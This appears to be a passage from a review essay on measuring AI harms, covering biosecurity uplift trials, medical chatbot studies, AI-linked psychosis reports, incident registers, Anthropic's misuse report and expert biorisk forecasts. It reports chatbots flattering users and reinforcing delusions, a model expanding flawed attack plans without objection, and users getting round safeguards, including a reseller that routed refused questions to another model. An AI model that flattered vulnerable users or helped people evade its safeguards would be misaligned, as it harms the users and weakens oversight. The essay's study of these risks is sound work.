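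Experts are harder to study than novices, who all know very little. A researcher three years past a doctorate and a professor with twenty years in virology differ so much that a small trial could easily end up with unequal groups. The post suggests a crossover design, in which each expert does one task with a model and a similar task without it. Half start with the model, and the researchers compare each person's two results. This design is common in medicine for conditions that a treatment relieves only temporarily. It would be less reliable here if experts who used the model first still remembered what they had learned from it during the second task. Another reader thought simple random assignment would be enough with about 100 experts.

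*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people between novice and expert, with basic university training in biology, could gain more from AI than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Active Site found no sign that prior experience changed the effect on cell culture, but it had deliberately excluded almost everyone with much experience.

### Uplift on paper and on screen

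Researchers have found much larger effects on tasks that need no laboratory. Zhang and colleagues, mostly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, gave novices questions from eight sets of biology tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that people with models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer and exaggerates the difference in accuracy. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with models, a little more than three times as high.

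On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts using the internet scored 22.2%. One of the longer virology tasks was an exception. Novices scored 53.4% on it with models and 58.2% without, effectively a tie. The team suspects this was because it had given everyone the key scientific paper, which left less for a model to find.

The study appeared at ICLR, the machine learning conference, and a clinician would probably find it less convincing than its headline result. Only ten people answered the written questions, and they alternated between using models and not using them, rather than doing so in random order. Another 47 did the programming tasks, usually one each. Ten people is a small sample however many questions they answer, because answers from the same person tend to be similar. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the effect,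 which appeared on seven of the eight sets of tasks and had an odds ratio with a confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

The models often did better without the novices. On a test of routine laboratory biology, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with access to models scored 25.3%. Most of the novices tried to check what the models told them, but those who deferred more tended to score higher. A novice who overrules a model on an advanced biology question will usually be wrong, even though checking an answer is normally sensible.

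For its 2026 evaluation of the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used people with far more training: biologists with doctorates but no experience of weapons. It asked them to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Six people had only the internet, ten had the older model Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview with its refusals removed.

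Participants with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than those with only the internet. Their protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for participants using Opus 4.6. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Even the best one had two critical failures, which is enough to make a protocol fail, so the improvement was too small to make a practical difference.

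The groups were too small for fine comparisons. An earlier group using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the group with the newer Opus 4.6. The difference may be due to chance, or to Anthropic having given the earlier group four days instead of three. Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 critical failures over five runs, about the same as the biologists who used it.

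In a second exercise, ten biologists used the model to plan a biological catastrophe. Outside experts judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model would elaborate on a participant's unworkable idea without pointing out the flaw. The exercise had no control group, so the evidence for what the model had contributed was expert judgment, the kind medicine ranks lowest.

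Controlled trials with people were rare until recently. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* compared seven AI companies in July 2025 and found that only Anthropic had reported one, with groups of eight to ten people. By September 2026, Anthropic was treating several of its models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from that month, says the company now concentrates on whether its models can replace expert researchers or substantially speed up their work. MCNAIR encouraged Anthropic to run more evaluations with people.

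### People asking about their own symptoms

Medical researchers have found a similar gap between the information a model can provide and what its users get from it. In a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either one of three chatbots or any source they liked.

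Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right kind of care in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group. Users often left out important details, and they didn't always adopt a chatbot's correct suggestions.

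This null result is harder to attribute to a lack of statistical power, because the trial had more than eight times as many participants as Active Site's and its outcomes were far more common. The result is limited because the participants were healthy people imagining an illness and the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old. But it is strong evidence that a developer can't learn whether a medical chatbot helps patients by giving the chatbot an exam.

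Such a gap is a reason for a hospital to keep a chatbot away from patients until someone has tested it with them. Biosecurity specialists may find the same gap reassuring, because people who can't get good medical advice from a model may not get good advice on virology either. But that reassurance may not last, because an attacker can spend months learning how to question a model, whereas a patient with chest pain has one chance to describe it properly. Anthropic's five unaided runs also suggest that the written part of the work may soon not require a skilled questioner.

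### Why a chatbot is harder to test than a drug

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them. One difficulty they described is keeping the control group away from the treatment. Patients who don't receive an experimental drug usually can't get it elsewhere, but anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. Active Site blocked AI tools on the laptops and network it provided, but four of its 76 control participants still reported using them occasionally. Leaving those four out did not change the result. At the end of a study, some practitioners let participants admit to cheating without losing their pay.

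A drug also stays the same during a trial, whereas a company can change a chatbot at any time without telling anyone. One interviewee noticed that the same model had started refusing more requests. If everybody gets the new version at once, researchers can still measure the effect of access over the whole period, but they can't tell which version caused it. Developers could solve this by guaranteeing access to a fixed version until a study ends.

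Researchers can't give the control group a convincing dummy chatbot the way they would give a dummy pill in a drug trial. People who know they have an advanced model may try harder or trust it too much. Active Site hid the groups from its assessors, which prevents biased marking but doesn't change what participants expect. Paskov and colleagues point out that these expectations distort the result only if the aim is to measure the model itself. If the aim is to learn what happens when people have chatbots, the expectations are part of the effect.

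Deciding what a control group should have is also getting harder. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so researchers increasingly have to create an "internet only" condition artificially. Comparing a new model with last year's would be more realistic, but could hide a series of small increases. The interviewees wanted researchers to agree on standard comparisons and state clearly which one they used.

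Readers often can't find out what a study did. Of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews, three were unlikely to be published, for commercial or security reasons. One interviewee complained that companies may not report whether participants had a day or a week. A clinician would be uneasy relying only on the published trials, since a company has an obvious reason to prefer some results to others. But a biosecurity specialist would worry that a full account of how volunteers used a model to plan an attack could itself be dangerous.

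### A year of work and four new models

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, according to Righetti's personal account on the website of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. He puts the cost of the VCT at about $0.4 million and that of LAB-Bench at $2.9 million, so the cost of a large trial is comparable to that of a good benchmark. But a benchmark's builders can rerun it on new models for very little, while a trial needs new participants every time. Staff were harder to find than money, and the project took the full attention of four people for more than a year.

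Four frontier models came out while the trial was running. The team gave participants two of them, but GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and the analysis of why the models had failed came nine months after that. AI companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

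Righetti proposes that companies test every model with benchmarks but run large trials only about twice a year, to check whether the benchmarks still predict what people can do. Once a laboratory has recruited participants, adding another model costs little. He also wants companies to build their safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because good safeguards take months to develop.

The proposal depends on being able to correct a mistake after release. If a trial finds that a chatbot already on sale gives novices serious help, its owner can tighten the filters the same day. With a model whose weights will be published, the developer would have to wait for the trial's results before releasing it.

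## Case reports, incident registers and records of use

Some harms are too rare for a trial to find. If a chatbot caused a psychiatric emergency in one user in 10,000, a trial the size of Bean's study of medical advice, with 1,298 people, would have about a 12% chance of including even one case. Drug trials have the same weakness, so doctors and regulators keep looking for harms after a drug goes on sale.

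Medical researchers studying a product's harms usually start from a case report. In 1961 William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, wrote a short letter to *The Lancet* about severe abnormalities in babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, and asked whether other doctors had seen them too. Such a report raises a signal, a reason to investigate further. Registers then collect similar reports from many places, though they seldom record how many people used the product without harm. To find out whether the product caused the harm, researchers need a comparison. A cohort study follows users and non-users to see who falls ill. A case-control study starts with ill and healthy people and looks back at what each group had used.

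Psychiatrists have been following this route since 2023 with one risk from chatbots, and they have not yet reached the end of it.

### Delusions and chatbots

A delusion is a false belief that a person keeps despite the evidence. Psychosis is a wider loss of contact with reality and often includes delusions. Futurism dates the first warning to August 2023, when the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard predicted that humanlike chatbots could reinforce delusions. In a two-page article in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, he proposed the hypothesis, without case reports to support it, that they might produce delusions in people prone to psychosis.

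Users, and especially their relatives, then began writing to him. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* sets out the research he wanted, beginning with case reports that clinicians would publish with their patients' consent. Newspapers described cases sooner, and by the summer of 2025 several had reported on people whose delusions grew during long conversations with ChatGPT. In a few months, Keith Sakata, a psychiatry resident at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), treated 12 patients whose psychosis seemed linked to heavy chatbot use. He said that AI was not the only factor, since some had recently lost a job or used alcohol or stimulants.

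*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first detailed cases from a clinic. The patient was a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis. After 36 hours on call with little sleep, she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot warned her that it could never replace him. During another sleepless night it also listed traces of him online, told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and assured her that she wasn't crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing she could talk to him.

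When doctors suspect a drug reaction, they look at what happens if the patient stops the drug and later takes it again. This patient more or less did both with the chatbot. Her delusions cleared up in hospital and came back three months later, after she had started using it again. But in hospital she had also taken antipsychotic medication and stopped her prescription stimulant. Before the relapse she had come off the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep while travelling. Any of these could explain why her delusions cleared up or came back. The second set of delusions also arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. It was running on GPT-5 by then, and she found it "much harder to manipulate".

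Pierre and colleagues therefore accept that a chatbot's role in such cases might be "more coincidental than causal", though they came to believe from the logs of the first episode that it had helped to form her delusions. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University who was not involved in the case, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

In later reports, too, the chatbot was not the only possible cause. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, printed excerpts in which a chatbot backed up a man's delusions and contradicted medical advice, but drugs had set off his mania. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, described a 13-year-old girl whose chat log held thousands of messages going back three months, but who also arrived at hospital with a fever, confusion and a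 week of total insomnia. The cause is clearest in a different kind of case, in which someone became psychotic after taking sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion, because doctors have long known that bromide can cause psychosis.

Even counting the cases requires care. The 2026 review *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* presents its evidence as a series of numbered cases, but Case 21 is a letter of expert commentary and Case 22 is a review of other research.

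### Ten million clinical notes

Østergaard's team then searched the records of a whole psychiatric service, which serves a Danish region of about 1.4 million people. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* describes how they searched more than ten million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings. PsyPost reports that the notes covered nearly 54,000 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. For 38 of these patients, the notes were compatible with harm from a chatbot, and 11 of the 38 had worsening delusions.

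These numbers are not enough to estimate a risk. Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives 0.07%, which is probably too low because many patients never mention chatbots to their doctors. Dividing by 126 instead gives 30%, which is probably too high because staff have little reason to record harmless use. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard describes the recorded cases as the tip of the iceberg and points to a clear rise over time. The rise could come from more harm, more people using chatbots, or more psychiatrists asking about them after reading the news.

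*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* searched records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States from December 2022 to April 2026 and found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. Three raters read each patient's notes. They judged that 28 patients had "AI psychosis", and in 18 of those cases they thought the chatbot had amplified the patient's ideas. They judged that another 17 patients had used AI neutrally. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes held no evidence that they had ever talked to one.

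Seventeen of those 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, a higher share than in the other two groups. This may be because early psychosis is a vulnerable time, as the study concludes, or because first-episode patients are younger and use chatbots more. The study notes that most of the cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, which was more prone to flatter and agree with users. This is weak evidence against GPT-4o, because about 23 of the 40 months searched came after its release, and ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users in that time.

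### Did the illness come first?

Sceptics suspect reverse causation, meaning that the illness leads to the chatbot use. A person who is becoming manic sleeps little and wants to talk a lot, and a chatbot is available at any hour. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who had already been diagnosed with psychosis and taken medication for six weeks when he began spending evenings alone with a chatbot. Delusions also incorporate current technology, as they once did radio and television. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, a viewpoint published in December 2025, explicitly makes no causal claims and uses "AI psychosis" only as a description.

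Coincidence alone would produce many cases of psychosis among chatbot users. Roughly 25 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so at that rate about 200,000 of them would develop one each year even if the chatbot were harmless. Many would have used it before they fell ill, and some would have chat logs showing this. If chatbots raised the rate by a tenth, there would be 20,000 extra cases a year, and no collection of case reports could distinguish them from the rest.

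A cohort study could show whether chatbot use or psychosis came first if it measured people's chatbot use before any of them fell ill. The Danish and Vanderbilt studies didn't do this, since everyone in them was already a patient. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford University that will compare patients' chat logs with their medical histories and treatment records. The dated messages should help to show which came first, but they won't settle it, because psychosis can develop for months before anyone notices.

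Østergaard thinks enough is already known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. His advice is sound even if causation hasn't been established, because asking a patient about chatbots takes a psychiatrist only a minute and a warning requires less proof than a ban.

### Half a million users a week

OpenAI, unlike the hospitals, could estimate how common such signs were among ChatGPT users. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. The Danish figure is also 0.07%, but this is a coincidence, because OpenAI's figure covers a week of messages and the Danish one covers nearly three years of patients' notes.

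The estimate measures how often such conversations happen, not why they happen. Like any count of something rare, it can also be badly distorted by small detection errors. If a detection system wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand, it would raise 800,000 false alarms, more than the estimate itself. It could also miss people who hide their symptoms or express them indirectly. Outsiders can't tell which error is larger, because only OpenAI has the conversations. A few may become public through court cases. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues note that seven lawsuits in November 2025 alleged that ChatGPT had caused severe psychological harm, including psychosis and suicide.

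### Simulated patients

Machine learning researchers can study the same risk before anyone falls ill, by scripting a vulnerable user's messages, sending them to a model and scoring the replies. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a benchmark by Yeung and colleagues in which the simulated users became more delusional as the conversation went on. They ran 16 conversations of 12 turns each on eight models, which gave them 1,536 replies to score. All the models reinforced delusions to some degree, and they did worse when the user only hinted at the delusion. That fits the UCSF case, which began with a question about a dead brother's online traces.

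Psychiatrists have also used the method. In a March 2026 paper in *JAMA Psychiatry*, Elaine Shen and colleagues tested versions of ChatGPT on psychotic prompts. According to Psychiatric News, every version gave inappropriate or partly appropriate replies at a rate the researchers considered unacceptable in a clinical setting.

Reverse causation isn't a problem in this benchmark, because the researchers decide what the user says. If two models get the same script and only one endorses the delusion, the difference is due to the models. But a scripted user delivers the next delusional line whatever the chatbot says, whereas a real user might calm down, get worse or end the conversation. The benchmark therefore measures how a chatbot responds to a delusion, but not how that response affects a person. Case reports do describe what happened to a person, but they can't isolate the chatbot's part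 in it.

### Device reports and incident databases

Hardly anyone has a duty to report harm from a general-purpose chatbot. Writers in Psychiatric Times (2025) complained that nobody was systematically monitoring the adverse effects of chatbots. They had to search academic databases and the news for examples.

American manufacturers of medical devices must tell the FDA when a device may have caused a death or serious injury, and must also report some malfunctions. *More than Algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found 266 reports about machine learning devices in the FDA's public database between 2015 and October 2021. Only 16% described actual harm. Most of the problems came from the data going into the device, such as a poor image. Mistakes in using a device made up 7% of the reports, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm as the other reports. Babic, Cohen and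 colleagues (2025) later counted 943 reports for AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023, nearly all of them about a handful of products.

Those numbers are small for hundreds of devices, but they don't show that the devices are safe. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects and found that a median of 94% went unreported. If AI devices were similar, only about one in 17 events would be reported. The unreported share could be even higher, because a doctor may never learn that software overlooked a tumour. Babic and colleagues add that the FDA's forms, which suit devices that break, are a poor fit for a model that gradually becomes less accurate as a hospital's patients change, the kind of failure that external validation is meant to catch.

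The best-known register for AI in general is the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that collects mostly news stories about harms and near misses. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. An incident normally has to reach the press to be included, so the total depends on what journalists find interesting. The database will include a fatal crash involving a self-driving car, but probably not the unreported case of a patient who followed bad advice about a painkiller.

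Incident registers can also overstate harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incident monitor that logged the Danish research itself as an incident. Its AI-written entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), refers to a study of 54,000 patients without mentioning that the notes suggested harm in only 38. It also states that chatbot use "has directly led to" worsening illness and suicides, which hospital notes cannot establish. A researcher using the monitor to count harms would need to check the evidence behind each entry.

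### Four years without an attack

Biosecurity specialists have almost nothing to register. There is no publicly known case of a successful biological attack carried out with a chatbot's help. Statisticians have a rule for what such a silence is worth. If attacks occur independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is

P(none) = e^(−λ*T*)

This chance falls to 5% when λ*T* is about 3. The highest rate compatible with seeing no attacks, at 95% confidence, is therefore about 3/*T*, which is why this is called the rule of three. (The same rule gave the 3% limit on the success rate of a chatbot attack that failed 100 times out of 100.) ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so *T* is about four years, and the absence of attacks can't rule out a rate as high as 0.75 a year, or three every four years.

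They are even less useful for judging the rates that specialists argue about. Righetti estimated the risk of an engineered epidemic at 0.15% a year before a more capable AI system and 1.0% after it. The chance of four years without an attack is 99.4% at the first rate and 96% at the second, so four such years barely favour the first over the second. Ruling out a rate of 1% a year would take three centuries without an attack.

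The rule also assumes that someone would notice an attack and that the rate stays constant. Neither assumption is safe, because an outbreak of a virus that already circulates could be mistaken for a natural one, and models have improved so much that the early years may be weak evidence about the current rate. If we count only from May 2025, when Anthropic took precautions over Claude Opus 4, the upper limit rises to about two attacks a year.

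### Five cases from Anthropic's logs

When there are no attacks to count, the next best thing is evidence of people seeking help with worrying work, and AI companies hold most of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) described five cases in which scientists used its model Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic believes no company had previously published such evidence from its own platform.

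| Research | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|
| Grant application to make chikungunya virus more transmissible, at a military institute | Safety filter blocked the requests; Claude later helped to edit papers from the project |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Weeks of help, but only from older and weaker models |
| Grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the smallpox family, evade immunity | Opus 5 drafted all of it in about an hour |
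| Catalogue of venom toxins, with software to optimise them | Help that the filter largely left alone |
| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Help that the filter largely left alone, including deliberately vague progress reports |

Anthropic banned the accounts but did not accuse anyone of intending harm. All five projects had possible benefits, such as vaccines or painkillers. The company judged that its help with the bird flu work was mainly clerical. It also checked 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In Anthropic's view, the cases showed that state-linked scientists doing dual-use research routinely get around its controls, but they were not evidence of an imminent threat.

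Some readers went further. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who saw the report before its release, told the New York Times that these were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, as Volz reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), took the cases as proof that people were already trying to use AI to do harm, but stressed that Claude had only helped them acquire knowledge faster and that the laboratory work remained. The physician Céline Gounder, who was also very worried, describes the orthopoxvirus project in *Anthropic report* (2026) as an attempt to help viruses dodge the immune system. In Anthropic's milder account, the applicant planned to delete a gene and confirm that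 this weakened the virus. Gounder's subtitle also credits the company with blocking all five cases, but its filter let through most of the work in three of them.

Gounder did print the best objections. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told her that nobody could determine from the report whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. The pathogens all cause disease today, so there are ordinary reasons to study them, and the US military also funds research on infectious diseases. To judge a project, he would want to see the scientists' publications, their funding and other evidence of a weapons programme in their country. A second expert, who asked to remain anonymous, said the cases could involve legitimate researchers who wanted the same tools as their American and European colleagues.

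This last point is hard to answer from Anthropic's evidence. The company doesn't offer its models in these countries, so any scientist there who uses Claude has to evade its controls, whether the aim is a vaccine or a weapon. Evasion is therefore weak evidence of intent. Independent raters could judge whether the five projects stood out by reading these logs mixed with logs from virologists in permitted countries, without knowing which were which.

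Nobody outside Anthropic can currently check the cases in its report. The company selected the cases it considered most notable, withheld the names of the institutions and countries along with many technical details, and made its own estimate of how much Claude had helped. It had good reason to withhold names, since identifying scientists who may be innocent could put them in danger. But readers have to rely on Anthropic's account, whereas Shah and Morrin could print excerpts from a patient's chats and the Vanderbilt team could have three people rate the same notes. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited the company for publishing the report and pointed out that no US policy required it to look for such cases. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), he said the public needs to know that someone is reviewing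 the most powerful models for national security risks.

A company's logs also cover only the use of its own models. The people behind the chikungunya requests reached Claude through a reseller's platform, and the platform's operator had returned within days of the ban. The operator had already built in a fallback that sent questions Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic has not said which model that was, or whether it answered.

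## Expert surveys and forecasts

Nobody knows of an epidemic started with a chatbot's help, so anyone who wants a probability for one has to ask people to estimate it. Biosecurity and AI safety specialists often do this because many of the events they worry about have never happened. Clinicians, however, have taught one another for more than thirty years to distrust such estimates.

### Opinion and evidence in medicine

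Supporters of evidence-based medicine still joke about choosing treatments on authority, which the movement has long opposed. Wieten reports that they call it GOBSAT, for "Good Old Boys Sit Around A Table".

A 2019 article by Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman, *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines*, separates what experts have observed from what they conclude, which makes the objection more exact. A surgeon who reports operating on 100 patients with prostate cancer, none of whom died of it, is giving evidence, but the claim that the operation works is an opinion, because the patients might have survived without it. Experts may also remember only some of their cases, and some experts have money or a reputation at stake. For one rare clotting disease, a guideline team asked specialists to state on a form how many patients they had seen and how large an effect each treatment had. The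 team rated the combined answers as very low-certainty evidence.

Nagavci, Andrews and colleagues (2026) report in *The Semmelweis Framework* that 66% of organisations that write clinical guidelines use expert opinion to make recommendations, mainly where evidence is lacking. Expert opinion is not a separate basis for a recommendation under GRADE, but 42% of the organisations that use GRADE rely on expert opinion when evidence is scarce. *Utilization of expert opinion in infectious diseases clinical guidelines* found that 32 of 66 guidelines allowed or used expert opinion, and that about 30% of the recommendations in those 32 were based on it or on a level of evidence that included it.

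Medical practice is therefore closer to biosecurity practice than the ranking suggests. But a clinician who gives an opinion has usually treated patients with the disease or a similar one. A virologist can describe how hard it is to grow a virus, but has never seen an AI-assisted epidemic. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, discusses formal methods for turning experts' judgements into probabilities and lists checking those probabilities against reality as a key unresolved problem. A weather forecaster can count how many of the days given a 10% chance of rain were wet, but nobody can do the same for engineered epidemics.

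### A forecast for 2028

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, by Williams, Righetti and colleagues, which it called the largest study of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons. The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain levels of ability. Twenty-two superforecasters gave similar answers to the same questions.

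| What the experts had to assume | Median chance of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The experts thought the safeguards would remove most of the added risk: measures by AI companies to stop users from getting around a model's refusals, and a law requiring companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders.

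The second and third rows are inconsistent. A high score on a written test is at best a sign that a model could help people make a virus, whereas the influenza scenario assumes that half of them already can. The scenario should worry the experts much more, but they gave it a slightly lower figure. Their answers are therefore better evidence that they expect AI to raise the risk than of how much each ability would add.

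The median respondent also thought no model would match the virologists until after 2030. Williams and colleagues then had teams of virologists take the test and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best team by April 2025.

Taken literally, that would put the forecast at 1.5%. Yet when the institute surveyed a new panel later in 2025, the median was still 0.3%, even though the new question also covered outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Some of the new panel may not have known about o3's score, or may have been less worried than the first panel. People may also be poor at predicting how news will change their minds. If so, companies and governments should be careful about tying their plans to what experts say they would believe if a model passed some test.

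As with the two yearly risks that Righetti estimated, a few years without such an event would barely help us judge which figure was better. It would take almost 250 such years in a row to favour the lower figure by twenty to one. This study also doesn't independently confirm Righetti's estimates, because he co-wrote it.

### Seventy-seven predictions of one trial

Active Site's laboratory trial of novices gave forecasters a related, checkable question. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of each group in the trial would complete all three core tasks.

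| Forecasters | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, models and internet |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | Between 8% and 30% | Between 16% and 40% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

Every group overestimated both the novices and the models. The superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least. Active Site had made a similar mistake when it planned the trial.

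The actual success rates are also uncertain, because only five people succeeded in the internet-only group and four in the group with models. A standard calculation gives a 95% range of about 2% to 15% for the internet-only group and 1% to 13% for the group with models. The overall median forecast of 12% for the internet-only group could therefore have been right about novices in general, but the virologists' 30% is very unlikely to have been. Every group's median forecast for people with models was outside the 1% to 13% range.

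The differences between the groups of forecasters are noisy. The virologists' forecasts for novices with models were higher than everyone else's, but not significantly (p = 0.065), and neither did their forecasts for the internet-only group differ significantly from the rest (p = 0.179). The difference between superforecasters and all the experts was even further from significance. Parry and colleagues also resampled the forecasters many times, and the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the draws. They call the order robust, which overstates the result, since up to a quarter of the draws disagreed. But they warn that one noisy result can't establish that forecasting skill matters more than subject knowledge.

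### Why the virologists expected so much

The virologists, who had the most relevant laboratory experience, thought 30% of novices would succeed without a chatbot. This is surprising because biologists often argue that tacit knowledge would defeat a novice who had one. The virologists' medians also imply the smallest proportional benefit from AI, a rise of a third, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The virologists' main mistake was about beginners, and they would have made much of the same mistake in forecasting a trial without AI.

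Parry and colleagues don't explain the mistake, but psychologists have described one like it. Tullis summarises research on the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know an answer overestimate how many others know it. Teachers of many subjects overestimate what their students know. In an experiment by Pamela Hinds, which the training company OpenSesame recounts on its blog, people predicted how long a beginner would need to learn simple tasks on a mobile phone. People with more expertise underestimated the time by more. A virologist who has spent twenty years growing cells may no longer notice how many small decisions the work involves.

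The beginners whom virologists meet are also unusual, because they have chosen to study biology, a laboratory has accepted them, and someone shows them what to do. Active Site's participants had goals and a stocked laboratory but no teacher. A virologist who pictured first-year graduate students would have guessed too high even if they remembered perfectly what those students could do. Asking virologists to predict the results of supervised beginners could separate the two explanations. If those predictions were right, the original error would have come from picturing the wrong kind of beginner.

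A third possibility is that superforecasters did well partly by habit. They tend to start from how often similar things succeed, and difficult projects with strict deadlines rarely do. That habit would have helped here whether or not they understood cell culture, but it would hurt them on a question where the true answer was high.

The experts in the 2025 study had made the opposite error, expecting AI to take more than five years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test. So experts underestimated how soon models could answer such questions but overestimated what novices could do with the answers. Always adjusting expert forecasts in the same direction would have made one of these errors worse.

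### From the laboratory to an outbreak

Parry and colleagues also asked their panel for the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The fifth of forecasters who best predicted the trial's result had a median of 0.18% and a range nearly as wide, so knowing the result in advance would not have removed much of this disagreement.

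Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The change was modest for people who had mostly been wrong about the trial, but it was defensible because the trial measured one part of the biorisk chain, used models that were already ageing, and didn't rule out a doubling of the success rate.

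The panel also considered an imaginary repeat of the trial in 2026 in which 25% of people with models succeeded and only 5% of those without, a fivefold uplift. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, roughly double. If AI multiplied the risk from some people by five and left all other risk unchanged, the total would rise by a factor of

1 + 4*f*

where *f* is the share of the original risk that came from those people. A rise from 0.3% to 0.7% implies that *f* is about one third. When half of the people with models succeeded, a tenfold uplift, the median was 1.3%, which implies a share of 37%. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but their answers are consistent with a belief that most of the danger comes from sources that a novice with a chatbot wouldn't affect, such as laboratory accidents, governments and trained scientists.

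The forecasters did not expect to see a fivefold uplift soon. Their median forecast for people with models was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. After the second survey, their estimates of outbreak risk were also much closer together. Parry and colleagues describe this as greater consensus, and suggest that it came from seeing both the trial's result and one another's forecasts. The consensus calls for caution if it came partly from seeing one another's forecasts, because people often move towards a group's answer whether or not it is right.

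### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Experts disagree even more about whether AI could escape human control. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) cites the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it near zero. To find out why experts differ so much, Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied.

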